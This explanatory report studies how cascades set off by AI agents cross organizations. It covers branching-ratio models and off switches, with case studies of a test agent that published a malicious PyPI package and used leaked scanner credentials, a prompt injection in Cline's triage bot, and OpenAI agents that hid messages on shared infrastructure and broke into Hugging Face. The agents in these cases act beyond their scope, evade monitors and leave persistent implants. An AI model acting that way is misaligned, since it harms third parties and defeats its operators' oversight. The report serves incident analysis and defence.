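# Stopping cascades that AI agents set off in other organizations' automated systems

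## How a cascade crosses organizations, and why each party can stop only part of it

A cascade is a series of automated actions in which each action sets off others. Engineers know cascades best from power grids and networks of connected devices. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025), a chapter on the reliability of AI agents, describes how one faulty component in such a system triggers unwanted changes in the components that depend on it. Companies now also run AI agents that place orders, negotiate prices and write code, and these agents' actions often affect other organizations' automated systems. A cascade that starts this way can pass through several organizations before a person sees any of it, and no organization along the way can stop all of it.

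Suppose a hotel chain uses an AI agent to buy supplies. The agent misreads a stock count and orders 4,000 towels instead of 400. The supplier's software accepts the order, detects that its warehouse is nearly empty and orders replacements from a mill. A carrier's booking bot books subcontractors' trucks for both shipments. Twenty minutes after the first order, a manager at the hotel chain sees that the agent ordered 4,000 towels.

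Even if the manager's firm, the supplier and the carrier all acted within a minute of one another, the mill would still be weaving towels. The manager can shut down the purchasing agent to stop new orders, but that does not affect the mill, whose contract is with the supplier, or the truck drivers, whom the manager has never heard of. The supplier can switch off automatic reordering and hold back whatever has not left the warehouse, but it can only ask the mill to cancel. The carrier can stop taking bookings but still owes the drivers who have accepted.

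Parts of this example already exist. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, cites Pactum's agents, which negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, and HappyRobot's agents, which negotiate freight rates for operators such as DHL. The other side of those negotiations is still mostly human. People in industry consulted for the framework in mid-2026 also described few systems of deliberately connected agents, even inside a single organization. The fully automatic version is close to current practice but probably not yet common.

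### Agents, workflows and off switches

The hotel chain's purchasing software is an AI agent, meaning a language model that plans, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid and colleagues use this loop to distinguish agents from other systems. The supplier's reordering software has no such loop. It is an automated workflow, meaning software that acts on an event, such as a new file or message, without a person's approval. Blocking the trigger is enough to stop a workflow, because it does the same thing whenever its trigger arrives, but an agent that meets a blocked path can plan another one.

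An operator is the organization that runs an agent or automated system and can shut it down. An off switch is any control a party can use to stop some of the actions in a cascade, such as a spending limit, a pause on reordering, or a marketplace's power to suspend an account.

Off switches do not always stop what they are meant to stop. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a company authorizes its procurement agent to spend up to $20,000, realizes during the negotiation that it meant $10,000, and lowers the limit in its own systems. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit several days later. The company's only remaining recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

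### Chains, loops and shared signals

The towel order is a chain in which each system accepts the previous system's output as valid input. To stop the chain, someone has to intervene at a step it hasn't reached yet. If the manager shuts down the purchasing agent after the supplier has reordered, the chain continues because it has already moved past the agent.

Fixing the original error may not stop the cascade either. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives an invented example. One coding agent changes a billing program and mistakenly leaves the last day out of each billing period. Another agent, working on the same file, finds that its own test now fails, and makes the test pass by leaving out the last day too. If engineers undo only the first change, the program still counts 30 days in March. The error remains because the second change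 also contains it, just as the mill's order stands even if the hotel chain no longer wants towels.

A feedback loop is a cascade whose later actions set off its earlier participants again. If the supplier's software raises prices when stock runs low, and the hotel chain's agent responds to rising prices by buying early, each system keeps triggering the other. Xing and Lin list loops that amplify small effects among the behaviors that arise only from interaction and are often hard to reverse. Any participant in a simple loop can break it by stopping, but this no longer holds when several loops overlap. Some overloads also continue after their cause is gone.

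Many systems can also react at once to the same signal, with none of them setting off the others. Reid and colleagues imagine a market with a few sellers of a similar service and a large population of shopping agents. One seller lowers its price slightly, and the agents switch to it en masse. Because the agents aren't triggering one another, there is no link between them to cut, and an operator that halts its own agent removes only one shopper. Whoever controls the signal, or the marketplace through which all the agents act, can do far more to stop the surge. The shared signal can also turn into a feedback loop. If the seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, which then raises its own price.

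These patterns have to be stopped in different ways, but they can look identical from inside one firm. A supplier that receives 300 unusual orders in an hour cannot tell from the orders alone whether 300 agents read the same price or one agent's mistake spread from buyer to buyer.

### Three tiers of common rules

How much of a cascade each party can see and stop depends on what the organizations agreed to beforehand. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of common rules that binds any two interacting agents. They assign each tier its own controls, ranging from human approval of large commitments to automatic pauses across a shared marketplace.

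Under singular governance, one organization governs every agent and can stop all of them, but it may still be slow to do so. Reid and colleagues describe an example from the AI Village, a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage lets agents built on several companies' models share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, OpenAI's model o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a fitting name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. Sage could have halted the agents at any time, but four of them searched for four days before a human stepped in, even though people had repeatedly told them there was nothing to find.

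In federated governance, several organizations run agents under a shared agreement, which they negotiate among themselves or accept from a platform. Reid and colleagues compare it to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and is routine because both follow one international framework. Each organization can still shut off its own agents, but a control that acts on everyone's agents at once has to come from the agreement or the platform.

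No one governs an open environment as a whole. Agents deal with counterparties that no one vouches for, and common rules exist only where participants choose to adopt them. When a failure spreads through shared infrastructure, such as a tool registry or an identity service, no operator can stop it alone.

The towel cascade does not fit neatly into one tier. The hotel chain has a contract with the supplier, and the supplier has one with the carrier, but nothing connects the hotel chain to the subcontracted drivers. A firm can also misjudge which tier it is in. Reid and colleagues warn that a company whose service agent talks to customers may believe it governs the entire system, even though a customer who sends their own agent has added one the company does not control. This is slightly at odds with their statement that an organization enters a tier by choosing to operate there, since some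 organizations will find out which tier they are in only afterward.

Cross-organizational opacity and cross-boundary irreversibility, in their terms, get worse at each boundary. Opacity means that a firm cannot inspect the design, settings or current state of another firm's agent, and that each firm's logs, identity records and monitoring stay on its own side unless somebody has built a way to join them. In the example, the hotel chain sees a confirmed order, the supplier sees a good sale and the carrier sees a busy morning, and none of them receives an alarm.

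Once an agent's action has committed two organizations to each other, or passed data from one to the other, the originating organization cannot undo it alone. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contract's dispute clauses or the law, all of which work only as fast as people or legal proceedings. Data is the worst case, because nobody can take back a copied customer list the way a mill might take back towels. Opacity makes this irreversibility more harmful, because more commitments and data transfers can build up before anyone acts.

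### How much of a cascade has to stop

Nobody can stop every action in a cascade, but a simple model gives an encouraging estimate of how much stopping is enough. Suppose each automated action reaches three other systems, and each of them responds with an action of its own half the time. One action then sets off 1.5 others on average. Russo calls this average the branching ratio, R, and compares it to the reproduction number of an epidemic.

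A single action leads, on average, to 1.5 further actions in the first round, 2.25 in the second, and 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, in the tenth. The total through the tenth round, including the starting action, is (1.5¹¹ − 1) / 0.5, or about 171 actions.

If off switches remove 40% of the links before the cascade begins, each action reaches 1.8 systems instead of 3, and R falls from 1.5 to 0.9. Each round is then smaller on average than the one before it, and the expected total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − R), or 10 actions. Russo uses the same formula and shows that the expected total rises steeply as R approaches 1, from 2 at R = 0.5 to 100 at R = 0.99.

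A cascade stops growing when R, the average number of further actions each action sets off, drops below one. If R starts at 1.5 and the parties cut a share c of the links, R falls to 1.5 × (1 − c), which is below one when c is more than one third. In general, the parties need to cut more than 1 − 1/R of the links, where R is the value before the cut. If each action sets off three others, they need to cut more than two thirds.

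A partial off switch can be enough to stop a cascade, but one operator may well control too few links. An operator that controls 5% of the links and cuts them all lowers R only to 1.425. The tenth round then has about 35 actions instead of 58, and the cascade keeps growing. If seven such operators do this together, they remove 35% of the links, which lowers R to 0.975 and the expected total to 40 actions. A shared platform, a service that many organizations' systems act through, might carry that many links by itself.

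R also falls if the receiving systems are less likely to respond. With all three links intact, lowering the chance of a response from 50% to 30% gives the same 0.9. How readily an agent responds can depend heavily on what reaches it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested four model set-ups on 20 scenarios. The agents carried out prohibited actions in 0 to 5% of runs on normal tasks, but in 40 to 95% of runs when they were given a record of unsafe work already in progress and told to continue. The researchers made those records with a modified model and tested a single handover, so they did not observe a cascade. Still, an operator that has only tested its agent alone, on normal tasks, has little basis for estimating R.

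### What the model assumes

The arithmetic treats all systems as about equally connected, but real networks often have hubs, which change the result. Russo compares two sets of ten software changes, where two changes are linked if they are open at the same time and modify the same file. In one set the changes form a ring, so each has two links, and an error that arrives along one link has one way onward. In the other, a single large rewrite is linked to nine small changes, which have no links to each other. The average number of links is lower in this set, at 1.8, but an error that arrives along a link has an average of four ways onward, because it has eight if it reaches the rewrite and none if it reaches a small change.

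Whether an error spreads depends on R, which is that onward figure, written as κ by Russo, multiplied by the chance that an error crosses a link. κ is the average squared link count minus the average link count, all divided by the average link count. For the rewrite, that is (9 − 1.8) / 1.8, or 4. If the chance of crossing a link is 30%, a large network wired like the ring has an R of 0.3, and the error dies out. A large random network with the same mix of hubs and small changes has an R of 1.2.

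In practice the gap can be much wider. Russo examined 33,105 changes that coding agents had submitted to 2,731 public code repositories. A change picked at random had about 2.6 links, while a change reached by following a link had about 108 further links. The data pool many separate repositories and count opportunities for errors to spread, not how often errors spread, and they don't directly measure links between firms. Still, they show that an average can be badly misleading, so an operator that estimates R from a typical participant may get a figure that is far too low. On the other hand, cuts at hubs achieve much more than the same number of cuts made at random.

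The model also tries each link only once, which is wrong for a feedback loop, where the same systems act repeatedly. It treats the links as independent too, which is less realistic when agents are built on similar language models. Reid and colleagues cite a comparison of more than 350 language models in which, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If one firm's agent accepts a bad order, the next firm's agent is therefore more likely to accept it.

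Rerouting is a more serious problem for anyone with an off switch. The calculation assumes that a cut link stays cut, but agents can open new routes. Russo notes that agents in one 2026 incident used a shared package cache as a message board. If agents get around half of a 40% cut, only 20% of the links stay cut, so R is 1.2 and the cascade grows.

The calculation above leaves out one limit that helps defenders: every cascade eventually runs out of systems to set off. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) describes this limit among cooperating language-model agents, where the finite number of agents and their limited capacity to communicate cap the growth. It also describes cascade sizes as highly variable when R is close to one, so individual cascades could differ widely from the "expected total of 10" above. If the number of follow-on actions from each action follows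 a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation around that 10 is 30. Most cascades would end after a few actions, and an occasional one would run past a hundred. Even at R = 1.5, about 42% of cascades would die out on their own.

### What a delay costs

All of this assumes that the cut comes in time. If the parties make the same 40% cut after the cascade has already run for some rounds at 1.5, the rate falls to 0.9, and each action in the latest round still leads, on average, to nine more before the cascade dies out (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9).

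| Rounds before the cut | Actions by then | Expected actions afterward | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 5 | 21 | 68 | 89 |
| 10 | 171 | 519 | 690 |

A ten-round delay turns 10 actions into 690, and three quarters of those come after the off switch has worked as designed. The cascade takes another 39 rounds to fall from 58 actions per round to below one. If a round takes a minute, the delay lasts ten minutes, about as long as the hotel manager might take to find the supplier's phone number.

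The parties therefore have to remove a much larger share of the links if they act late. After ten rounds, they would have to remove about 78% of the links to keep the final total near 200, whereas removing just over a third at the start would have ended the growth.

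## Software packages that other companies' systems installed automatically

Most software includes packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers' tools download from public package registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Much of this downloading is automatic. A company's build system may fetch the latest version of a hundred packages every night, and security firms' scanners fetch new uploads within minutes to check them for malware. Anyone can publish a package with a free account, so one upload can set off automated workflows in organizations its publisher has never heard of.

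Any cascade that spreads this way passes through the package registry, which is the only party that can block every new download of a package at once. In July 2026, PyPI blocked downloads of a malicious package within 18 minutes of an AI agent publishing it, but the agent still got into a security company's database.

### A test that reached the real PyPI

The agent was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. It was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, a test of hacking ability in which a model has to find secret information on another machine. Irregular, a company that builds such tests, had designed the exercise around a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompt described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection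 open. Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards it puts on released models, to measure what the model could do.

Claude planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI and wait for the fictional company's systems to install it. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment that numbers the model's actions up to 1,881. Claude reached the real internet at action 30 and settled on its plan between actions 60 and 69. It took more than 1,300 further actions to get a package onto PyPI, most of them spent trying to open the necessary accounts. Fifteen outside systems soon installed the package and ran its hidden code. One of them, a security vendor's scanner, leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter the vendor's live database.

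Claude did not know the vendor existed when it uploaded the package. The scanner's automatic response gave Claude something new to act on, which made this a feedback loop. After PyPI quarantined the package, Claude prepared another malicious one. It stopped only because the session timed out, and nobody at Anthropic, Irregular, PyPI or the vendor halted it.

### Eighteen minutes, fifteen scanners

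Anthropic has given three different figures for how long the package was available. Its July report put the time at roughly one hour. The September assessment first put it at about 90 minutes, which Anthropic corrected to less than an hour on September 10.

In *Edition 14* of a newsletter, the journalist Hakan (2026) followed up a tip from a member of an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the web. The member had identified the package as mlflow-ui, a name that made it look like part of MLflow, a popular machine-learning tool. PyPI's public log shows that an account created the project on July 18 at 11:27 UTC and that PyPI quarantined it within 18 minutes. Quarantine blocks downloads while administrators examine a project. The timing fits the entry on mlflow-ui in OSV, a public database of software flaws and malware. That entry, *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), has a publication time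 of 11:43 UTC the same day.

Anthropic never gave a date for the incident, so the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) files it under July 30, the day of the disclosure. The identification of mlflow-ui still looks sound, because the threat-tracking site OffSeq's page *mlflow-ui (PyPI) · Malicious Code* lists the transcript Anthropic released among its references for the package. Eighteen minutes is consistent with "less than an hour" and is the better figure because it comes from the registry's own log.

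The July report described the fifteen machines only as real systems, one of which belonged to a security company, so the other fourteen could have belonged to ordinary businesses. In September Anthropic wrote that it believed all fifteen belonged to security vendors, which were deliberately installing new packages in sandboxes (isolated environments) to check them. Anthropic didn't name the vendors, but the download figures support its belief. Hakan found 19 downloads of mlflow-ui through Python's standard installer that day, against 778,243 for the genuine mlflow. (Claude published three versions, so one system could account for several downloads.) Hardly anyone except a scanner had a reason to install a package that was minutes old and had a name nobody had used before.

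The damage therefore stayed small partly because the package was obscure. In March 2026, human attackers published malicious versions of two packages that already had users, litellm and telnyx. PyPI (2026) reports that the malicious versions of litellm, which programmers use to call language models, were available for 2 hours and 32 minutes and were downloaded more than 119,000 times. The times in Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* imply a window closer to three hours. PyPI's figures average about 780 downloads a minute, so even if the package had been quarantined after 18 minutes, there would have been about 14,000 downloads.

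The Telnyx package was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. The first report arrived after 1 hour and 45 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 57 minutes later, so more than half of the exposure came after that report. This delay occurred even though no administrator had to approve the quarantine. PyPI gives more weight to reports from a pool of trusted reporters, and it quarantines a package automatically when the reports carry enough weight.

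### Why the scanners passed the cascade on

A scanner can read a package's code without running it, but this may not reveal what well-disguised malware does. Many scanners therefore install the package and watch what happens. In *Anthropic Incident*, a post for the security company StepSecurity, Sharma (2026) explains that Python packages can run code during installation and again when another program loads them. A scanner that installs a malicious package to check it can therefore be attacked in the process.

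That is safe only if the code can't reach anything worth stealing. StepSecurity runs each package in a fresh environment that it destroys afterward, keeps credentials out of that environment, and records every outgoing connection. Sharma is describing a product the company sells, and wrote partly to make clear that StepSecurity was not the vendor in Anthropic's report. The advice still follows from how packages work, and the leak shows what happens without it. Anthropic's July report suggested that the vendor's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install, while the September assessment described the fifteen systems as sandboxed. Both can be true, because a sandbox may isolate hostile code from the host machine and still contain a password to a database elsewhere.

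The litellm attack also went through a security scanner. According to Snyk, litellm's build system automatically ran a tampered version of the scanner Trivy, which the attackers used to obtain the credentials for publishing litellm. Trivy itself had been turned into malware, whereas the scanner that installed mlflow-ui was doing its normal job. In both cases, a security tool ran hostile code that could reach credentials the tool did not need.

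Scanners probably also ended the exposure, so the incident does not show that they should stop installing new packages. The OSV entry came from Amazon Inspector, a scanning service, and its timestamp is about 16 minutes after the project's creation, just before the latest time at which PyPI can have acted. The July report attributes the removal to PyPI's own automated systems, but PyPI's account of telnyx shows that those systems can act on outside reports. Hakan also links to a story in the Austrian newspaper Der Standard that, according to its web address, is about a Viennese who stopped Anthropic's spyware. Most likely, people who run scanners reported the package and PyPI's software then removed it. If no scanner had installed the package, the credentials would have been safe, but it might have stayed up long enough for somebody else to install it.

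Dependency cooldowns, which PyPI recommends to developers, also depend on scanners. A company with a cooldown refuses any version of a package until it has been public for a set time, such as a few days. A one-day cooldown would have blocked the malicious releases of mlflow-ui, litellm and telnyx, which were each available for less than a day. But waiting helps only if scanners examine the package in the meantime. Scanners can't wait themselves, so they have to be able to run malware without losing anything.

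### Nine days without a warning

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| July 18, 11:27 UTC | Claude's account creates the project on PyPI |
| July 18, 11:43 UTC | OSV publishes its malware entry |
| July 18, by about 11:45 UTC | PyPI quarantines the project |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets |
| July 23 | Anthropic starts reviewing test transcripts and stops all cybersecurity evaluations |
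| July 24 | Anthropic identifies the PyPI incident and two others |
| July 27 | Anthropic sends notices to Irregular and three affected organizations |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its report |

PyPI reacted in minutes, but Anthropic, the operator, took days to stop its evaluations. When it did so on July 23, the run that published mlflow-ui had almost certainly been over for days, since the runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours. Stopping the evaluations protected others from later tests but was too late to protect the vendor.

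Each party had different information about the incident. PyPI knew the package was malicious, but it had only an account name and no sign that the package came from an AI company's test. Anthropic had a complete record of the agent's actions and reasoning, but nobody had read it. The two affected organizations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not detected anything themselves. Anthropic did not specify whether the security vendor was one of them, though it had notified everyone affected by September. For at least nine days, then, Anthropic had not warned the vendor that an outsider had used its credentials.

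An emergency contact scheme, which lets one organization quickly reach someone at another who can act, could have shortened the three days between Anthropic's discovery and its notices. It could not have shortened the six days before the discovery, when nobody knew that anyone needed to be contacted. Another company's disclosure prompted the review, and without it the incident might have stayed unnoticed in the archive much longer.

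The July review covered 141,006 test runs but missed some others that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among the missed runs, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine. By then, the third party had gone about seven months without hearing from the operator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that an initial filter picked out, and found nothing else as serious.

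### Could anyone have stopped the agent?

Only the companies running the test could have shut Claude down. Outsiders might still have tried to reason with it, and Anthropic's September experiments give some idea of how it would have responded. Anthropic replayed parts of the transcript with changes and recorded what the model did next.

One experiment tested the effect of inserting a message stating that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Claude stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one further turn of its own work, and 40% of the time after three turns. Without the message, it never stopped. A request to stop can work on an agent like this, but its effect may wear off within a few steps.

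Hints that the systems were real made Claude more likely to write that the target might be real, but it carried on at about the same rate. An explicit notice that a host was on the public internet stopped Claude from trying to upload by the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload instead. An outside company that discovers an agent in its systems may therefore have to tell it bluntly that the systems are real, and even then the agent may not drop the plan.

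These results changed Anthropic's view of the incident. In July, Anthropic considered it closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude seemed to believe that it was in a simulation. For the September assessment, researchers showed each tool output from the run in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, Claude had clearly concluded that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now describes the model's reasoning as biased toward finishing its task, and its behavior as reckless. This evidence weakens the case for relying on an agent to notice harm and stop by itself.

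#### Monitors

Automated monitoring would have been faster than a person reading transcripts, but not every monitor would have worked. One that reviews transcripts after the fact flagged only about 1% of Claude's actions, because it also accepted Claude's repeated claim to be in a simulation. When the researchers gave the monitor only the messages, the actions and their results, without Claude's reasoning, it flagged about half.

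Another monitor, which checks each action before it runs, would have denied 66% of them. Claude often responded to a denial by trying something similar, but its workarounds were simple, and Anthropic expects that this monitor would have blocked most of them.

After the incidents, the company built a stricter control, which is described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). When a model tries to get out of its test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, a monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the September tests, the new monitors reliably caught what happened in these incidents. This is encouraging but expected, since they were designed with those incidents in mind.

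#### A way to give up

In another of the July incidents, an automatic shutdown made matters worse. An unreleased research model was attacking its assigned target when the target machine reached its 24-hour limit and shut down. The limit did not stop the agent, which went looking for the missing machine, reached the public internet and broke into an unrelated company's system.

Anthropic replayed this case with a command that let the model end an impossible task without penalty. From the point where the target disappeared, the model used it every time, within four turns. The early Opus 4.6 in the January incident already had such a command and tried it, but an error in the test software kept it from working. Nobody had checked that the command worked, though it was one of the easiest safeguards to provide. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run, and between those attempts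 it got into the third party's machine.

Anthropic now asks outside evaluators to confirm that an exercise is solvable, to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to monitor runs and stop any that go out of scope. They should also phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. Newer models behave better but not reliably. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The simulation used auditing software to provoke such actions, so the rates in ordinary use are probably much lower.

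### A revoked credential that still worked

An earlier case shows a registry's limits when the weakness is on the side of a package's own maintainers. Cline is an open-source coding agent that programmers install from npm. In early 2026, its maintainers were using an AI bot to sort issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone could post on the project's public page. The security researcher Adnan Khan found that text in an issue could steer the bot. This is called prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. An outsider could use the bot to get the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline.

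Khan reported the problem privately at the start of January, got no useful answer and published his findings on February 9. Within hours, the maintainers removed the bot. They then revoked (cancelled) a credential, but it was the wrong one. On February 17 someone used the credential that still worked to publish an unauthorized release, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, on the machines of people who updated. The release stayed up as the current version for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads before the maintainers replaced it and revoked the right credential.

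Cline's maintainers had far more warning than PyPI had in July, with more than a month after the private report and another eight days after the public one. Cancelling the publishing credential was the right response, since it would have prevented the release altogether, but they believed they had cancelled it when they hadn't. A quick attempt to publish with the old credential would have exposed the mistake.

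The clean version of Cline stopped further installations of OpenClaw but did not remove existing copies. Because OpenClaw was a separate program, each user had to find out about it and delete it. It was also a legitimate product that many people install on purpose, so malware scanners were less likely to flag it.

### When the packages publish more packages

Unlike mlflow-ui and the Cline release, the Shai-Hulud worm could spread by itself. It moved through npm in September 2025, and a new version appeared that November. The worm searched a developer's machine for publishing credentials and used them to release infected versions of that developer's other packages, which then reached more developers. In terms of the branching ratio, every infected maintainer with several popular packages was a hub.

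After the September outbreak, GitHub, which runs npm, removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. This stopped those packages from reaching new victims, but anyone with a stolen credential that still worked could publish again under a trusted name. Maintainers therefore also had to revoke their credentials.

GitHub also announced shorter lifetimes for publishing credentials and stricter login requirements, but it was still phasing these in when the worm's second wave arrived. It did not permanently revoke npm's older, long-lived credentials until December, because thousands of automated release systems depended on them and sudden revocation would have broken those systems.

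In July 2026, PyPI began rejecting new files for any release more than 14 days old, according to an announcement by Seth Larson of PyPI (quoted in Willison, 2026). Someone with a stolen credential can still publish a new version, but can no longer add an altered file to an old one. This protects companies that use cooldowns, because they rely on old releases staying as they were when people checked them. Larson knew of no case in which an attacker had added files to an old release this way.

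### What removal leaves running

Quarantining a package at a registry stops new downloads from that registry but does not affect copies that companies have already stored in their own caches and mirrors. A build system that uses one of these copies can keep installing the package days after the registry has blocked it.

Registries can make those copies easier to find. PyPI now publishes a machine-readable status for every project (active, archived or quarantined). A company could have its systems check the status of every package they have installed and shut down any that PyPI has quarantined. PyPI's decision would then take effect at other organizations without anyone having to contact them. This would work only for companies that have set up the check, and a false alarm about a popular package would shut down healthy systems at all of those that use it.

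A registry can do nothing about code that has already run, as with OpenClaw after the Cline release. Stolen credentials are even harder to deal with, because their owner may see no sign of the theft. PyPI could not cancel the security vendor's credentials, which gave access to the vendor's database. The vendor could have cancelled them in minutes if it had known they were stolen.

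## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

OpenAI's staff had more warning than Anthropic's, none of whom were watching when Claude published its package on PyPI. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI's staff investigated a group of agents that were scanning the company's internal network, worked out which test the agents belonged to, and let the test continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13 without knowing who ran them, and OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

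### The alert of June 27

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards on its released models, in an environment with no direct internet connection. The agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that fetches packages from public registries and stores copies. Many agents shared an Artifactory installation that OpenAI ran itself. In May, agents in training runs began using it to leave messages for one another.

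According to OpenAI's August 26 technical report, a security monitoring tool raised the June 27 alert. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the rest of the network. On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

They do not seem to have noticed that agents had taken administrator control of Artifactory the day before. Responders found out on July 5, after the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and caused an outage. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early the next day. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the leaders of the July 5 response were unaware of the board, even though the June responders had identified it and another team had seen an agent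 use one in late May.

OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7. Six minutes after midnight UTC, agents reached the public internet through a flaw that the rebuild had not fixed, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

It is hard to say whether stopping the run on June 27 would have prevented the intrusion. The July outage interrupted the agents, but they were back on the internet about a day after the restart. A similar pause in June might have gained OpenAI only a few days. To prevent the intrusion, OpenAI would have had to keep the test off until it understood what the agents were doing. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, but wrote "should have" in a blog post published the same day.

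### From the break-in to the last shutdown

On July 9, agents took over an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone on the internet, and they used it as their base for attacking Hugging Face. On July 10, one agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server early on July 11, and that afternoon an agent ran a command on another server.

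Over the next two days, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length from Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions. The last was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, about 46 hours after that first command. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the tests.

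Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday, July 16, dates the discovery to "earlier this week," probably Monday, July 13. The agents had spread through the company's systems over the weekend. Language models that sort Hugging Face's security alerts had linked several signals. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. It also revoked credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used.

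OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17. It did so as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data.

At 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity around Artifactory that had no apparent connection to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of a machine outside their test environment.

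On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company, and they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory and the same outside storage account. Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI learned it was responsible while asking for help with what looked like a separate problem.

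OpenAI blocked all new ExploitGym runs that day and announced its involvement on July 21. By July 23, its staff had reported that every workload using the main model's family was shut down. On July 25, the company stopped all training and use of the main model. On July 29, it found and shut down one more version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic. Turning everything off took ten days, even though OpenAI owned all of it and no longer doubted that it should.

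### What outside systems did automatically

The agents depended on other organizations' automated workflows at almost every stage. Hugging Face's servers automatically open the datasets that users upload, for example to return the first few rows. The agents uploaded datasets that made these servers reveal secrets and later run commands. When an agent proposed a change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories, the build system ran the agent's code before anyone accepted the change. The application on Modal ran code that strangers submitted. A public screenshot service opened a page that an agent had written, then sent back a picture containing the data the agent wanted.

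Each of these systems did roughly what its owner had built it to do, as the scanners did in the PyPI incident. None of the owners had to make a decision for the cascade to continue.

One path led back to OpenAI. The agents stored a malicious package in a user's account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1 in its report, then had OpenAI's Artifactory fetch it. Processing the package gave the agents control of Artifactory again. OpenAI could have broken this feedback loop at its own end by blocking Artifactory from fetching files from that account, if it had known about the account before July 19.

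Some of what the agents set up could also keep working after they were shut down. They left a program on Hugging Face's servers that checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had shut down every agent on July 12, no new instructions would have arrived, but the program would have kept checking until Hugging Face removed it. Inside OpenAI, key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage still worked after their runs ended. Agents in a separate test found it on July 19 and used it to make themselves administrators.

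### What each party could see and switch off

The last two columns of this table are inferences from who controlled which system.

| Party | What it saw or could see | What it could switch off | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alerts on June 27, July 5 and July 19, and records of the agents' reasoning that no monitor was checking | The test, the models and its own Artifactory | Programs the agents had left on other companies' machines |
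| JFrog, maker of Artifactory | Flaws that OpenAI reported to it, the first on July 6 | Flaws in the copies it hosts for customers, by fixing them | OpenAI's copy, which only OpenAI could update or take offline |
| Organization 1 | Someone using a customer's account with valid credentials | That account and the files in it | Copies that OpenAI's Artifactory had already fetched |
| Modal | A customer's application running code, as it normally did | That application | The agents' other routes to the internet |
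| Modal's customer | Code arriving at its open application | The application, or public access to it | Anything the agents had already sent on to Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face | Linked security signals and then, in its logs, most of the attack | Its servers, its credentials and the uploaded datasets | The agents, whose operator it could not identify |

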